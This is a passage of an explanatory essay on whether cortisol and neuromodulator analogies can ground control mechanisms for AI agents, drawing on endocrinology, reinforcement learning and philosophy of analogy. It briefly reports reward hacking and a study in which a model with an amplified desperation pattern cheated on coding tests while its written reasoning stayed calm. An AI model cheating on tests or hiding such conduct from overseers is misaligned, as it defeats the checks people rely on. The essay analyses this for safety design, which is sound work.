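# Hormones and neuromodulators as design principles for controlling AI systems: when the biological analogy holds

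## What hormones and neuromodulators do, and what it means to borrow them

Hormones are chemicals that glands release into the blood to change the activity of distant cells with matching receptors. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that change how neurons respond and learn rather than passing on a specific message. Together, they adjust growth, energy use, sleep, alertness, mood and learning, often in many organs or brain regions at once. The human body makes more than 50 hormones, according to *What Is a Hormone?* (2024), a primer from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences.

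AI researchers have taken ideas from animal learning for decades, and some have proposed artificial versions of hormones and neuromodulators as a way to control AI systems. Control here means shaping and limiting what a system does, through training, architecture or intervention while it runs. These chemicals are an appealing model because a rise in one of them can shift a whole animal's behaviour, and feedback then brings the level down again. A comparable signal might make an AI system more careful in everything it does, but a variable named "cortisol" might share only the hormone's name and have no such effect.

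### Synapses, neuromodulators and hormones

The brain's fastest chemical signals each pass from one neuron to just one other. At a synapse, the junction between the two, an electrical pulse makes the sending neuron release a chemical, and receptors tens of nanometres away on the receiving neuron respond within about a millisecond. Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024), in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*, contrast this "wired" arrangement with the looser one that most neuromodulators use.

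Neurons often release neuromodulators at sites with no receiving cell directly opposite. These chemicals spread through the fluid between cells over micrometres to millimetres and act on any cell in range that has the right receptor. Their effects last seconds, minutes or sometimes hours, as Zhang, Monteggia and Kavalali report in *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* (2025). They write that neuromodulators "bias, gate, or tune" the processing of other inputs, so a neuron may respond differently to an input it has received before. They cite an experiment by Tang and Trussell in a region of the brainstem where hearing and other senses converge on the same neurons. Serotonin strengthened the inputs from several senses and weakened the purely auditory ones. A chemical that spreads widely can therefore have opposite effects on two inputs to the same cell.

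Neuromodulators have seemed to rise and fall evenly across the brain partly because the instruments used to measure them were slow. Özçete and colleagues put the concentration of dopamine at hundreds of millimolar where a packet of it opens, and estimate that it falls to the nanomolar range within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres. Zhang and colleagues cite a recent measurement of dopamine release in hotspots smaller than 5 micrometres that lasted about 100 milliseconds, which is close to synaptic precision. Modelling dopamine as a single number shared by a whole network therefore follows the older, simpler account.

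Hormones travel furthest because the blood carries them throughout the body, but they act only on cells that have receptors for them. For example, thyroid-stimulating hormone and thyroid hormone both circulate in the blood, yet the first affects only the thyroid gland while the second affects cells throughout the body (Young, 2025, *Endocrine Function*).

### Cortisol from release to shut-off

Cortisol shows how the parts of a hormone system fit together. Under stress, neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, release corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH). CRH makes the pituitary gland release adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH) into the blood, and ACTH makes the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, produce cortisol. The medical reference work StatPearls (2026) describes this chain in detail. Cortisol begins to leave the adrenal glands within minutes, and its level peaks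 about 15 minutes after the stressor starts, according to the review *Quantitative Lateral Flow Assays for Salivary Biomarker Assessment*.

Proteins in the blood bind about 90 per cent of cortisol, and only the rest passes easily into cells. Inside a cell, cortisol binds to the glucocorticoid receptor, and the pair moves into the nucleus and turns certain genes up or down. Nearly every cell type has this receptor, but the result depends on the tissue. The liver makes more glucose, muscle breaks down protein, and immune cells become less active. The effects of these gene changes take about an hour to appear. Receptors at the cell membrane produce other effects within minutes, as Krugers and Joëls explain in *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner* (2025).

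Meanwhile, the liver inactivates cortisol, and the kidneys convert some of it into inactive cortisone, which other tissues can turn back into cortisol. Holland-Frei Cancer Medicine's *Pharmacokinetics of Corticosteroids* (2003) gives cortisol a half-life of 66 minutes at normal levels. If the adrenal glands stopped releasing cortisol, a tenth would remain after roughly three hours and forty minutes.

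Breaking down cortisol would not end the response on its own, because the glands could keep releasing more into the blood. But cortisol also acts on the hypothalamus and the pituitary to reduce the release of CRH and ACTH. This is negative feedback, in which a rise in the output reduces the drive behind it. One feedback route works through genes and takes between 15 minutes and 2 hours, while another works within seconds. *Differentiation between genomic and non-genomic feedback controls yields an HPA axis model* therefore treats the two separately. *Paraventricular Hypothalamic Mechanisms of Chronic Stress Adaptation* points out that the slow route alone would end the response too late. A lasting excess of cortisol, as in Cushing syndrome, wastes muscle and weakens bone, while a deficiency, as in Addison disease, causes fatigue and low blood pressure.

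*Labels Matter* objects to cortisol's nickname, "the stress hormone", as a misleading simplification even within biology. Several other chemicals act in the same response, and cortisol's own effect on behaviour changes with time. Krugers and Joëls, whose review covers mainly studies of male animals, describe an early phase, up to about 15 minutes after the stressor, in which attention narrows to whatever stands out and individuals fall back on simple habits. More than an hour later the pattern roughly reverses, and choices become more flexible and goal-directed. These effects can last for hours, even after the hormone's level has fallen.

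In one series of experiments, rodents had to find an exit hole and people had to find a card. Stress made them switch from using the layout of their surroundings to following a cue near the target. They still solved the task, but this kind of habit copes badly with change, so whether stress helped depends on what the next task requires.

### The learning agent and the language model

Most of the AI vocabulary needed here comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent takes an action, and its environment returns a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, which can differ from the immediate reward. *Introduction*, the first chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's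 textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a state that always yields a low reward but has a high value because states with high rewards regularly follow it.

Agents usually have to estimate values from experience. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a standard rule for doing so, which reads as follows when α stands for the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

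V(s) is the estimated value of the present state, r is the reward just received, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. The bracket holds the gap between the agent's new estimate and its old one. The learning rate, α, sets how much of that gap the agent closes, so with a gap of 10 and α = 0.1, the estimate rises by 1. *Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), gives the rule of thumb that an α of 1/N averages over roughly the last N experiences. An agent with a high learning rate therefore adapts quickly but also forgets quickly.

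The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This small difference is enough to make the agent prefer the quicker route. At γ = 0 the agent considers only its immediate reward.

A further setting, the inverse temperature β, governs how strictly the agent picks the option that looks best. A common formula makes the probability of an action a equal to

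exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

where Q(a) is the agent's estimate of how good that action is and the sum runs over every available action b. Suppose two actions have estimates of 4 and 6. At β = 1 the agent picks the better one 88 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1 the figure is 55 per cent, which is close to tossing a coin. A low β wastes some reward but lets the agent explore, and that matters when its estimates are wrong.

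Learning rate, discount factor and inverse temperature are single numbers that affect much of an agent's behavior but carry no information about any particular state. Textbooks describe neuromodulators in the same way, and in 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that particular neuromodulators regulate these settings in the brain.

A language model is a network of artificial neurons that predicts text, and training fixes the strengths of the connections between them. When the trained network processes a passage, it computes a new set of numbers, layer by layer, called its internal activations, which researchers can record or alter while the model runs. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports patterns of activation in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts such as desperation. It describes these patterns as mainly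 "local", meaning that they track the emotion relevant to the text at hand rather than a lasting state of the model, so they have no obvious counterpart to cortisol's slow decay.

### Metaphor, heuristic and design principle

People compare AI systems with animals for quite different purposes, and they can use the word "stress" for any of them. One purpose is metaphor, which helps people talk. If someone says "The coding agent is under stress, because its tests keep failing," colleagues understand at once. But the sentence gives them no reason to build anything, and it is hard to think of a result that would prove it wrong.

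Biology can serve as a heuristic, a source of ideas to try. For example, stressed animals fall back on habits, so a designer might give an agent a stress variable that rises with each failure and see what happens. The biology is used only to come up with the trial. A failed trial would not show that the biology was wrong, and a successful one might work for reasons unrelated to stress in animals.

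A design principle gives a reason to expect success: "A stress variable that rises with each failed test, decays over the next fifty steps and blocks file deletion while it is high will prevent destructive mistakes, because those mistakes cluster after repeated failures." An engineer can check that reason before building anything. If the mistakes occur at random, or mostly after a long run of successes, the reason is false and no longer supports the design. Whether the reason comes from biology is a separate question.

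A biological analogy can be useful as a heuristic. Sutton and Barto write that biological learning systems originally inspired many of the core algorithms of reinforcement learning, and the inventors of those algorithms did not need a guarantee in advance that the ideas would work. Using an analogy for more than inspiration takes more work. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024) start with what a neuromodulator seems to signal in animals, look for a measurable counterpart in the agent, write a formula that turns the measurement into a setting such as the learning rate, and then test the agent. This method can also show when not to borrow a neuromodulator. They leave serotonin out of their example agent because the evidence does not support a single interpretation of what it signals.

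When the aim is performance, engineers can mostly set aside the question of what makes a hormone analogy a design principle rather than a metaphor. If an agent with artificial dopamine wins more games than the agent without it, they can keep the addition whether or not the name is accurate, because the score measures roughly what they want and they can repeat the test.

Control is harder, because a limit on behaviour has to hold in situations that nobody tested, including rare ones where a single failure does serious damage. A good average score is weak evidence about those situations, so confidence in the limit has to depend much more on the reason for expecting it to hold. The score may also be misleading, as in the reward hacking Murphy describes, where an agent maximises the reward it was given and still does something its user never wanted. Visible behaviour may be misleading too. When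 Anthropic's researchers artificially strengthened the desperation pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model cheated more often on coding tasks with impossible requirements. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical throughout, so an overseer who read only the text would have seen nothing wrong.

A biological name can make this worse by suggesting a behaviour that no one has checked. According to Krugers and Joëls, the first effect of the stress system is to narrow attention and favour habit, but an engineer might add artificial cortisol to an agent because "stress" sounds like caution. If the agent's habits include cheating on tests, a faithful copy of the system could well make it cheat more.

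## When an analogy gives a reason to expect a design to work

An engineer might argue that because cortisol helps animals cope with threat, a cortisol-like signal will make an AI agent cautious. This is an analogical argument, which starts from known similarities between two systems and concludes that they are alike in some further way. The system used for comparison, here the animal, is called the source, and the system the conclusion is about, here the AI, is called the target.

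Nobody has found a general rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones, or even a plausible candidate, according to Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). But philosophers and psychologists have proposed several partial tests, and the cortisol argument does badly on most of them.

### Why counting similarities fails

The simplest test of an analogy is to count the properties two things share, but the count depends on how someone lists them. John Stuart Mill held in the nineteenth century that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they share any further property is 0.9. Suppose cortisol and a "stress" variable in software both rise after a setback, reach a peak and then fall. That could be listed as one similarity or three. The person making the argument usually chooses, and Mill's probability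 changes with that choice.

Engineers have a worse problem, because they build the target of the analogy themselves. If a critic objects that the stress variable does not decay as cortisol does, the designer can easily add a half-life of 66 steps. That makes the variable more like cortisol but gives no evidence about whether the agent will be cautious.

An exact similarity can also be irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Each swan matches itself, if one swan matches another then the second matches the first, and two swans that match a third also match each other. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

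People are easily drawn to the wrong kind of similarity, a likeness in surface details rather than in structure. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to argue for a course of action by comparing the situation with something else. Each situation had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film in its surface details, 70 per cent of participants drew on the film, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. An engineer who watches an agent fail test after test and thinks of stress may be responding to the same kind of surface likeness.

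### Hesse's three requirements

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed requirements for analogical arguments that depend on how the similarities are connected rather than on how many there are. The source and target must share observable properties (material similarity). In the source, those properties must be causally related to the feature that the argument infers in the target. There must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that causal relation.

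Most later philosophers have found the demand for observable similarity too narrow. Electric current in a wire and fluid in a pipe obey equations of the same form, and physicists have made good use of such matches even when the systems look nothing alike. An artificial hormone could therefore be a sound borrowing from biology even if it looks nothing like a real hormone.

The causal requirement is a bigger problem for the cortisol argument. The argument infers that cortisol makes animals cautious because it helps them cope with threats, but an animal can cope by fighting, which is not cautious, as well as by running or hiding. So the engineer needs evidence that cortisol makes animals avoid risks, and the evidence from people is mixed. The review *Understanding Risky Behavior* concludes that a lasting rise in cortisol makes people more averse to risk. Another review, *Testosterone, Cortisol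 and Financial Risk-Taking*, reports an experiment in which cortisol increased risky choices, and adds that nearly all the results in this area come from men.

Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues (2024), in *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, looked for experiments that changed stress hormones directly with drugs, which is closer to what an engineer would do to an agent. Only 17 of the 6,375 references they found met their criteria. Drugs that act like cortisol had no effect on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but probably affected choices under risk in a way that depended on timing. Sarmiento and colleagues also list experiments that used the same stressful social task and the same gambling game, in which players inflate a balloon for money until it bursts. Some found that stress reduced risk-taking, some found that it increased risk-taking,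 and one found no difference. In a more recent experiment with the same game, *Risky decision-making in the balloon analogue risk task*, the experimenters gave people cortisol and a drug that stimulates noradrenaline release, expecting the combination to increase risk-taking.

The link from cortisol to caution is therefore weak in the source, before anyone has even looked at an AI.

Hesse's causal requirement may be too strict as a general rule. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He suggested that lightning would also share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal rods. He was right, although he knew of no causal connection between this property and the other twelve. But he treated the analogy only as a reason to run a test, and ended the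 passage with "Let the experiment be made".

The requirement about essential differences needs a similar adjustment. Heat flows from hot to cold much as a fluid flows downhill, and physicists once treated it as a fluid. But a fluid keeps its total amount, whereas heat can turn into mechanical work, and Hesse held that this discovery made the analogy unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that which differences are essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A difference is critical if it removes something the borrowed mechanism needs to work. An AI has no blood, but this hardly matters if its program can pass a number to every part of the system. Its lack of receptors that evolved to turn cortisol into a response is a critical difference, because the number does nothing until training or a programmer determines what each part should do with it.

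### Gentner's systematicity principle

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that a feature is more likely to carry over from source to target if it belongs to a system of connected relations than if it stands alone. She called this the systematicity principle. A copy of the whole stress axis has such a system, because one signal triggers a second, the second triggers a third, and the third suppresses the first. By this standard, the copy gives a better reason to expect animal-like behaviour than a lone variable called "cortisol" would.

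The philosophical objection is that making an analogy more systematic can make its conclusion less probable. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like the lakes, while the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer. The analogy with present-day Mars is therefore more systematic, but ancient Mars was more likely to have life, because the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold.

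A faithful copy of the stress axis could fail in the same way. If an agent has bad habits, including the early, habit-driven phase of the stress response would match the animal more closely but may make the agent less cautious.

Gentner now describes systematicity mainly as a preference that people show when they draw analogies. The resulting "candidate inferences" must still agree with what is known about the target and, where there is a goal, be relevant to it. On that reading, the Mars case is consistent with her account, but an engineer cannot cite the richness of a biological copy as evidence that the copy will behave well.

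### Bartha's conditions and Norton's facts

Bartha's own account starts with the connections between features within the source, and only then compares the source with the target. The first of its two conditions, "prior association", requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over. The second, "potential for generalisation", requires that there be no compelling reason to rule out the same connection in the target.

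His favourite illustration comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. If two neighbouring sides add up to a fixed length c and one of them is x, the area is x(c − x), which is greatest when x = c/2, so the sides are equal. The proof needs a formula for area, a fixed total and a method for finding a maximum. Each of these has a counterpart for boxes with a fixed surface area, so it is reasonable to conjecture that the cube has the largest volume. The many other differences between rectangles and boxes can be ignored because they involve features the proof does not use.

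Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, turns this into a usable test. The designer identifies the critical factors, which are the features essential to how the source works. At least one must be known to have a counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one.

The original cortisol argument never reaches this test because it does not specify how cortisol would produce caution. Suppose the engineer adds that threat raises cortisol, that cortisol makes an animal fall back on its habits, and that those habits are fairly safe because they have kept the animal alive so far. This is a much better argument, and it makes safe habits a critical factor to check for in the agent. If the engineer knows that the agent has learned to cheat on tests, then the agent lacks the safe habits that the mechanism requires, and the argument fails however closely the artificial hormone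 resembles the real one.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test can identify when an analogy supports a conclusion. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he denies that any universal principle guarantees that things that share some properties also share others. He argues that an analogy supports a conclusion only when some particular fact about both systems supports it. Galileo, for instance, saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain tops. His conclusion was justified because straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on the moon just as they do on the earth. Norton remarks that Galileo could equally well have compared the moon to a face turning towards a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up first.

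For the stress variable that blocks file deletion, the equivalent fact would be that the coding agent's destructive mistakes follow repeated failures. If they do not, evidence about stress hormones gives no reason to expect the variable to work.

Bartha objects that Norton's standard would throw out many reasonable analogies, because early in an inquiry the shared fact is often what people are trying to find. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms might give off light as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched for whole-number ratios among the frequencies of light from hydrogen. They had no independent evidence for the comparison, and it turned out to be wrong, but the search was sensible. Bartha's objection seems fair for research, but it applies much less to an engineer who has finished the research and wants to deploy the agent. At that stage, Norton is right to demand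 facts about the target.

### Earning a trial without earning confidence

Distinguishing two senses of "plausible" makes the disagreement easier to settle. In the probabilistic sense, a plausible claim has some degree of probability, which a good analogy raises. In the modal sense, calling a claim plausible means that it deserves investigation, without implying how probable it is. Bartha intends his test to establish only that a conclusion is a serious possibility.

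In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing new compounds against muscle spasms when he noticed that one, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine had done this before. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that he was right. The curled tails were a good reason to run those tests, but they weren't strong enough evidence to make the tests unnecessary.

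An analogy can justify trying a design without making it more likely to work. The philosopher Rune Nyrup argues this in *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, using the example of physicists who, from the late 1920s, modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. The model at first gave accurate figures only for light elements, and they had little reason to think it true. But they already understood drops, so the model would be easy to develop and its explanations easy to understand. In 1938–39 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used it to explain nuclear fission. Artificial cortisol has some of the same appeal, because biologists have already worked out equations for cortisol feedback.

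Nyrup gives a formula for whether a hypothesis H is worth pursuing. In simplified form it is

value of pursuing H = P(H) × (value of the outcomes if H is true) + P(not H) × (value of the outcomes if H is false) − cost

where P(H) is the probability that H is true. The outcomes in the second term include accepting H by mistake, and safety work differs from most science in how much that can cost.

Suppose a cortisol-like signal has a 10 per cent chance of making an agent safer. A signal that works is worth 100 units, and testing it in a trial uses 1 unit of resources. Engineers adopt any signal that passes the trial. A signal that works always passes, and one that does not work has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. For an agent that plays games, adopting a useless signal might do 20 units of harm, so the value of the trial is 10 − 0.9 − 1 = 8.1. For an agent that can delete customers'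 records, the harm might be 1,000 units, because people would trust the agent with more than they should. The value of the trial is then 10 − 45 − 1 = −36, even though the analogy is equally good in both cases. The engineers could still run the second trial if they decided beforehand not to release the agent based on that trial alone, since this would remove most of the expected loss of 45.

### What the mechanism does, why, and under which constraint

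A designer who borrows a mechanism from biology needs to know what it does, why it does it and which constraint it evolved to meet. A physicist who compares an atomic nucleus to a liquid drop doesn't have to change the nucleus, but the designer has to build something based on the analogy.

Sapolsky (2021), in *Glucocorticoids, the evolution of the stress-response, and the primate predicament*, points out that glucocorticoids, the group of hormones that includes cortisol, often act indirectly. They can strengthen the effects of other signals, prepare an animal for a future challenge, or reverse the early effects of the stress response during recovery. A copy of a hormone that mainly amplifies another signal will have nothing to amplify if the engineer leaves that signal out.

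Glucocorticoids protect an animal during a physical emergency, such as an attack by a predator, but too much of them over a long period does damage. Evolution has balanced these effects differently in different animals. Bird species that live longer tend to have lower levels, since they have more time to suffer the damage. Pacific salmon breed only once, and their glucocorticoids rise so high on the journey upriver that the hormones kill them soon after spawning. If researchers remove a salmon's adrenal glands during the migration, it does not die soon after spawning.

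Natural selection favours stress responses that leave more copies of an animal's genes, even if, as can happen in salmon, the response destroys the animal. An engineer who wanted to copy the natural setting of cortisol would have to choose between the salmon's and a long-lived stork's, and biology provides no basis for making that choice for an AI.

Sometimes an AI system does face the same constraint as an animal. *Ever at the ready for events that never happen* describes the "better safe than sorry" principle, under which an animal does better to flee ten times too often than once too seldom. If being eaten is 1,000 times as bad as fleeing, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. A coding agent may face a similar imbalance, because pausing to ask a person takes a minute, while deleting a database can set work back by months. This is a reason to make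 the agent pause at small signs of trouble, but an engineer could reach it from the imbalance alone, without knowing about cortisol. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly proposes that designers use constraints as a resource instead of replicating the conditions of evolution.

### Function, algorithm and physical implementation

The designer also has to decide how much of the mechanism to copy. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a biological system: the goal it serves, the process that achieves the goal, and the physical parts that carry out the process. In the case of cortisol, they look roughly like this:

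| Level | In the animal | A copy in software |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Deal with a threat, then return to normal | Restrict risky actions when trouble builds up, then lift the restrictions |
| Algorithm | A widely shared signal rises with threat, acts on two types of receptor and reduces its own release | A shared variable rises with failures, triggers different responses at low and high levels, and slows its own rise |
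| Physical implementation | Glands, blood, receptors and genes | A detailed simulation of the chemistry, or hardware that imitates it |

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, recommend borrowing the brain's functions and algorithms, and regard its physical details as less relevant. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) likewise advises roboticists to use more biological principles without trying to copy biology faithfully.

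Biology usually has most to offer at the level of the algorithm. At the level of function, "be careful when things go wrong" only restates what the engineer already wanted. The two types of cortisol receptor are more informative. According to Sarmiento and colleagues, one type binds cortisol about ten times as strongly as the other. Many receptors of this type are therefore occupied even at rest, and they set how sensitive the stress system is. The weaker type fills up mainly at the daily peak and under stress, and it helps to end the response. A single signal can therefore keep a system ready at low levels and shut the response down at high ones. An engineer might well not have thought of this mechanism, and could copy it in a few lines of code.

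Readers cannot tell from a biological name which level a designer has copied. *S-AI-Recursive* (2026) describes a family of AI systems with artificial hormones, including one called Alertine that governs "defensive vigilance" in a cybersecurity system. Vigilance is a function, and whether Alertine has anything else in common with a hormone depends on how the signal rises, what it acts on and what brings it down.

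### If it works, does it need a reason?

Many engineers would consider most of this unnecessary. Hassabis and colleagues write that, from an engineering perspective, "what works is ultimately all that matters." Dropout, for example, is a training method that uses only a random subset of a network's units to process each example. The randomness of real neurons helped inspire it, and it helps networks handle data they have not seen before. Engineers can use it without defending the comparison with neurons. On this view, they can simply try designs, because the soundness of an analogy does not determine whether the resulting design works.

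This reply works for performance, but not for safety claims about situations that nobody can test beforehand. Suppose engineers run an agent with artificial cortisol on 1,000 tasks and it never deletes anything important. An agent that makes this mistake on 0.3 per cent of tasks would still pass the trial about one time in twenty, and would make about 3,000 such mistakes over a million tasks. Even this calculation assumes that later tasks resemble the earlier ones, which may not be true if the agent has new tools or someone is trying to deceive it.

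Knowing why a design works can tell us more than a trial because it also helps us predict where the design will stop working. In *Disanalogies as a failure of De-idealization*, Molinari recalls Galileo's drawing of two bones, one from a small animal and one from a large one. If every length of an animal triples, its weight increases 27-fold but the cross-section of its bones only ninefold, so each square centimetre has to carry three times the load. Someone who knows why bones hold weight can therefore predict that the small animal's proportions will fail at some size, which someone who had measured only small animals might not expect.

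Similar reasoning applies to the stress variable, which rises only when a test fails. It would not rise if an agent misread an instruction, passed every test and confidently deleted the wrong folder. An engineer who knows why the variable is supposed to work can see this gap, but could not find it from a record of 1,000 successes alone.

This also affects which parts of a borrowed design can support a safety guarantee. *NeuroAI and Beyond* notes that layered networks trained by deep learning make robots flexible but lack the safety guarantees of model predictive control, which plans each movement from an explicit model of the robot and its limits. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (2026) proposes that a biological design is worth its extra complexity in an AI agent when it enforces a hard property by construction, instead of relying on optimisation to achieve it.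 In the coding agent, the block on deletion could be such a property, since an engineer can check in the code that no delete command gets through while the variable is high. The engineer has to study the agent itself to learn whether the variable will be high at the right moments, because that depends on how the agent makes its mistakes.

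## How to test whether the biology adds anything beyond the name

Suppose engineers give a coding agent the stress variable that blocks file deletion after repeated failures, and its destructive mistakes fall by half. They may credit the biology. But the variable also made the agent delete fewer files overall, and any rule that did so might have worked equally well. Five tests help to tell these explanations apart:

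1. Write the mapping explicitly. List each part of the biological mechanism beside its counterpart in the software, and mark the parts that have none.
2. Remove the biological names. Describe the system in ordinary technical language and check whether it is a known method.
3. Compare it with a matched baseline, a system that has the same resources but no biological component.
4. Ablate the component (remove or disable it) and vary its dose.
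5. Derive a new prediction that could fail. Ideally it says how the system will go wrong, in a way that the plain description would not have suggested.

These tests come from several literatures and are not an established procedure. The explicit mapping comes from research on analogy and engineering design, and requiring a prediction that could fail is a general scientific standard. The other three tests draw mainly on a long dispute about optimisation algorithms named after animals.

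### Writing out the mapping

Beside the cortisol system, the stress variable looks like this:

| Cortisol in the animal | Stress variable in the agent |
|---|---|
| A threat starts the response | A failed test raises the variable |
| Blood carries cortisol throughout the body | Only the deletion check reads the variable |
| Different tissues respond in different ways | One response, a block on deletion |
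| The liver and kidneys inactivate cortisol | The variable decays over fifty steps |
| Cortisol reduces its own release | No counterpart |
| Behaviour is habitual at first and more flexible later | No counterpart |

Only two of the six rows match closely, and the agent has no signal that changes its behaviour as a whole, the feature that made hormones appealing. The variable may still be useful, but evidence about cortisol gives it little support.

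Designers often borrow a detail of an organism when they mean to borrow its mechanism. *Design problem solving with biological analogies* (Cheong, Hallihan and Shu, 2014) uses enzymes to explain the difference. "Enzymes are ribbon-shaped" describes a thing, "enzymes bind to other molecules" describes a function, and "enzymes bind to other molecules to perform biochemical activities" describes a strategy. Designers need the strategy because it connects a means to an end.

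Cheong and Shu (2013), in *Using templates and mapping strategies to support analogical transfer in biomimetic design*, tested whether a template could help engineering students find the strategy in a biological text. The students filled in a sentence stating what acts on one thing to achieve an effect on another, as in "lysozymes destroy bacteria to protect animals". In one problem, they read a short text about the enzyme lysozyme and had to protect an optical instrument from moon dust. To follow the analogy, a design has to destroy or dissolve the dust. Students also proposed covers, wipers and suction, which leave the dust intact. In the other problem, they had to separate waste paper from plastic after reading how mucus in the airways traps microbes and tiny moving hairs carry them out. Some proposed sticks or tunnels, which resemble the hairs and airways but do not provide a way to separate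 the materials.

The template was difficult to fill in. Of the 58 students whose work Cheong and Shu analysed, 31 completed it correctly for the waste problem and 42 for the dust problem. Cheong and Shu found that the template reduced the number of false analogies when students applied it properly, and that instructions to match the parts one to one helped further. Cheong and colleagues describe the improvement from the template as only marginal.

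They also recorded nine teams, 30 students in all, as they talked through similar problems. Teams that kept recalling existing products were less likely to use the whole analogy, and teams that criticised their ideas more were more likely to find it. Observing nine student teams cannot establish causation, but an engineer who hears "stress response" might similarly remember a familiar safety cut-out and look no further into the biology.

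Even a careful mapping can copy the wrong part, because an organ's structure often does not reveal its function. Niklas and Walker (2021), in *The Challenges of Inferring Organic Function from Structure*, explain that many structures are compromises between several functions, while others contribute little or nothing to what the surrounding system does. Cortisol adjusts blood sugar and immunity as well as behaviour, so part of its timing may suit the liver and be useless to a coding agent.

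Niklas and Walker accept that a false model of an organism can inspire a successful design, and that a model can leave out almost everything. A cylinder is a good model of a cow for calculating the cow's heat loss, but "a cylinder rolls whereas a cow walks". An engineer therefore has to say what the copy is for before deciding which missing parts matter.

Susan Stepney and colleagues proposed building such a copy in stages. They worked on artificial immune systems, which are algorithms inspired by how the body detects and remembers infections. In their approach, researchers first use experiments to build a model of the biology. They then reduce that model to an abstract computational framework, and only then write an algorithm for a particular problem. Lee and colleagues' method for neuromodulators also uses measurable quantities and formulas as intermediate steps between the animal and the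 agent.

For cortisol, the biological model could be the equations that biologists already use for its feedback. Engineers could remove the fast feedback route from the equations, see whether the response ends too late, and keep that route in the framework if it does. They could probably replace the liver chemistry with a simple rate of decay. They would then have a reason for each part they kept before writing any code for the agent.

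### Removing the names from optimisation algorithms

Optimisation means searching for the inputs that give the best value of some measure, such as the pipe sizes that make a water network cheapest. When checking every possibility would take too long, engineers often use a metaheuristic, a general method for finding good solutions that doesn't guarantee the best one.

Simulated annealing, one of the best-known metaheuristics inspired by nature, was introduced in 1983. It imitates the slow cooling of molten metal, whose atoms move randomly and gradually settle into a low-energy arrangement. The algorithm makes random changes to a solution and always accepts an improvement. It accepts a change that makes the solution worse by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. If Δ is 2, the probability is 37 per cent at T = 2 but about 2 per cent at T = 0.5. The search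 can therefore escape from a poor solution early on and settle down later. Removing every word about metal leaves a rule for accepting worse solutions, which Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, calls the method's true novelty.

He is much more critical of the algorithms that followed, which took their names from bees, bats, musicians and the flow of rivers. He compares inventing them to renaming quarks "meat" and electrons "vegetables" and presenting this as a discovery in particle physics. His main example is harmony search, introduced in 2001 and based on jazz musicians playing together. A "harmony" is a solution, a "note" is the value of one of its variables, and the "harmony memory" is a stored set of solutions. A harmony "sounds better" if it scores better on whatever the user wants to optimise.

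Harmony search stores a set of solutions, makes a new one by combining and altering them, and keeps it if it is better than one already in the set. Dennis Weyland argued in 2010 that this was a special case of evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates from around 1970. He later proved this formally, and in *A critical analysis of the harmony search algorithm* (2015) he concludes from the proof that the best version of harmony search can never outperform the best evolution strategy.

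The bat algorithm, published in 2010, is a good case to work through line by line. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, compare it with particle swarm optimisation, a method from 1995 in which many candidate solutions, or particles, move through the space of possible answers. Each particle has a position x and a velocity v, and the standard rule for one dimension is

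v ← ωv + φ₁a(p − x) + φ₂b(l − x)

x ← x + v

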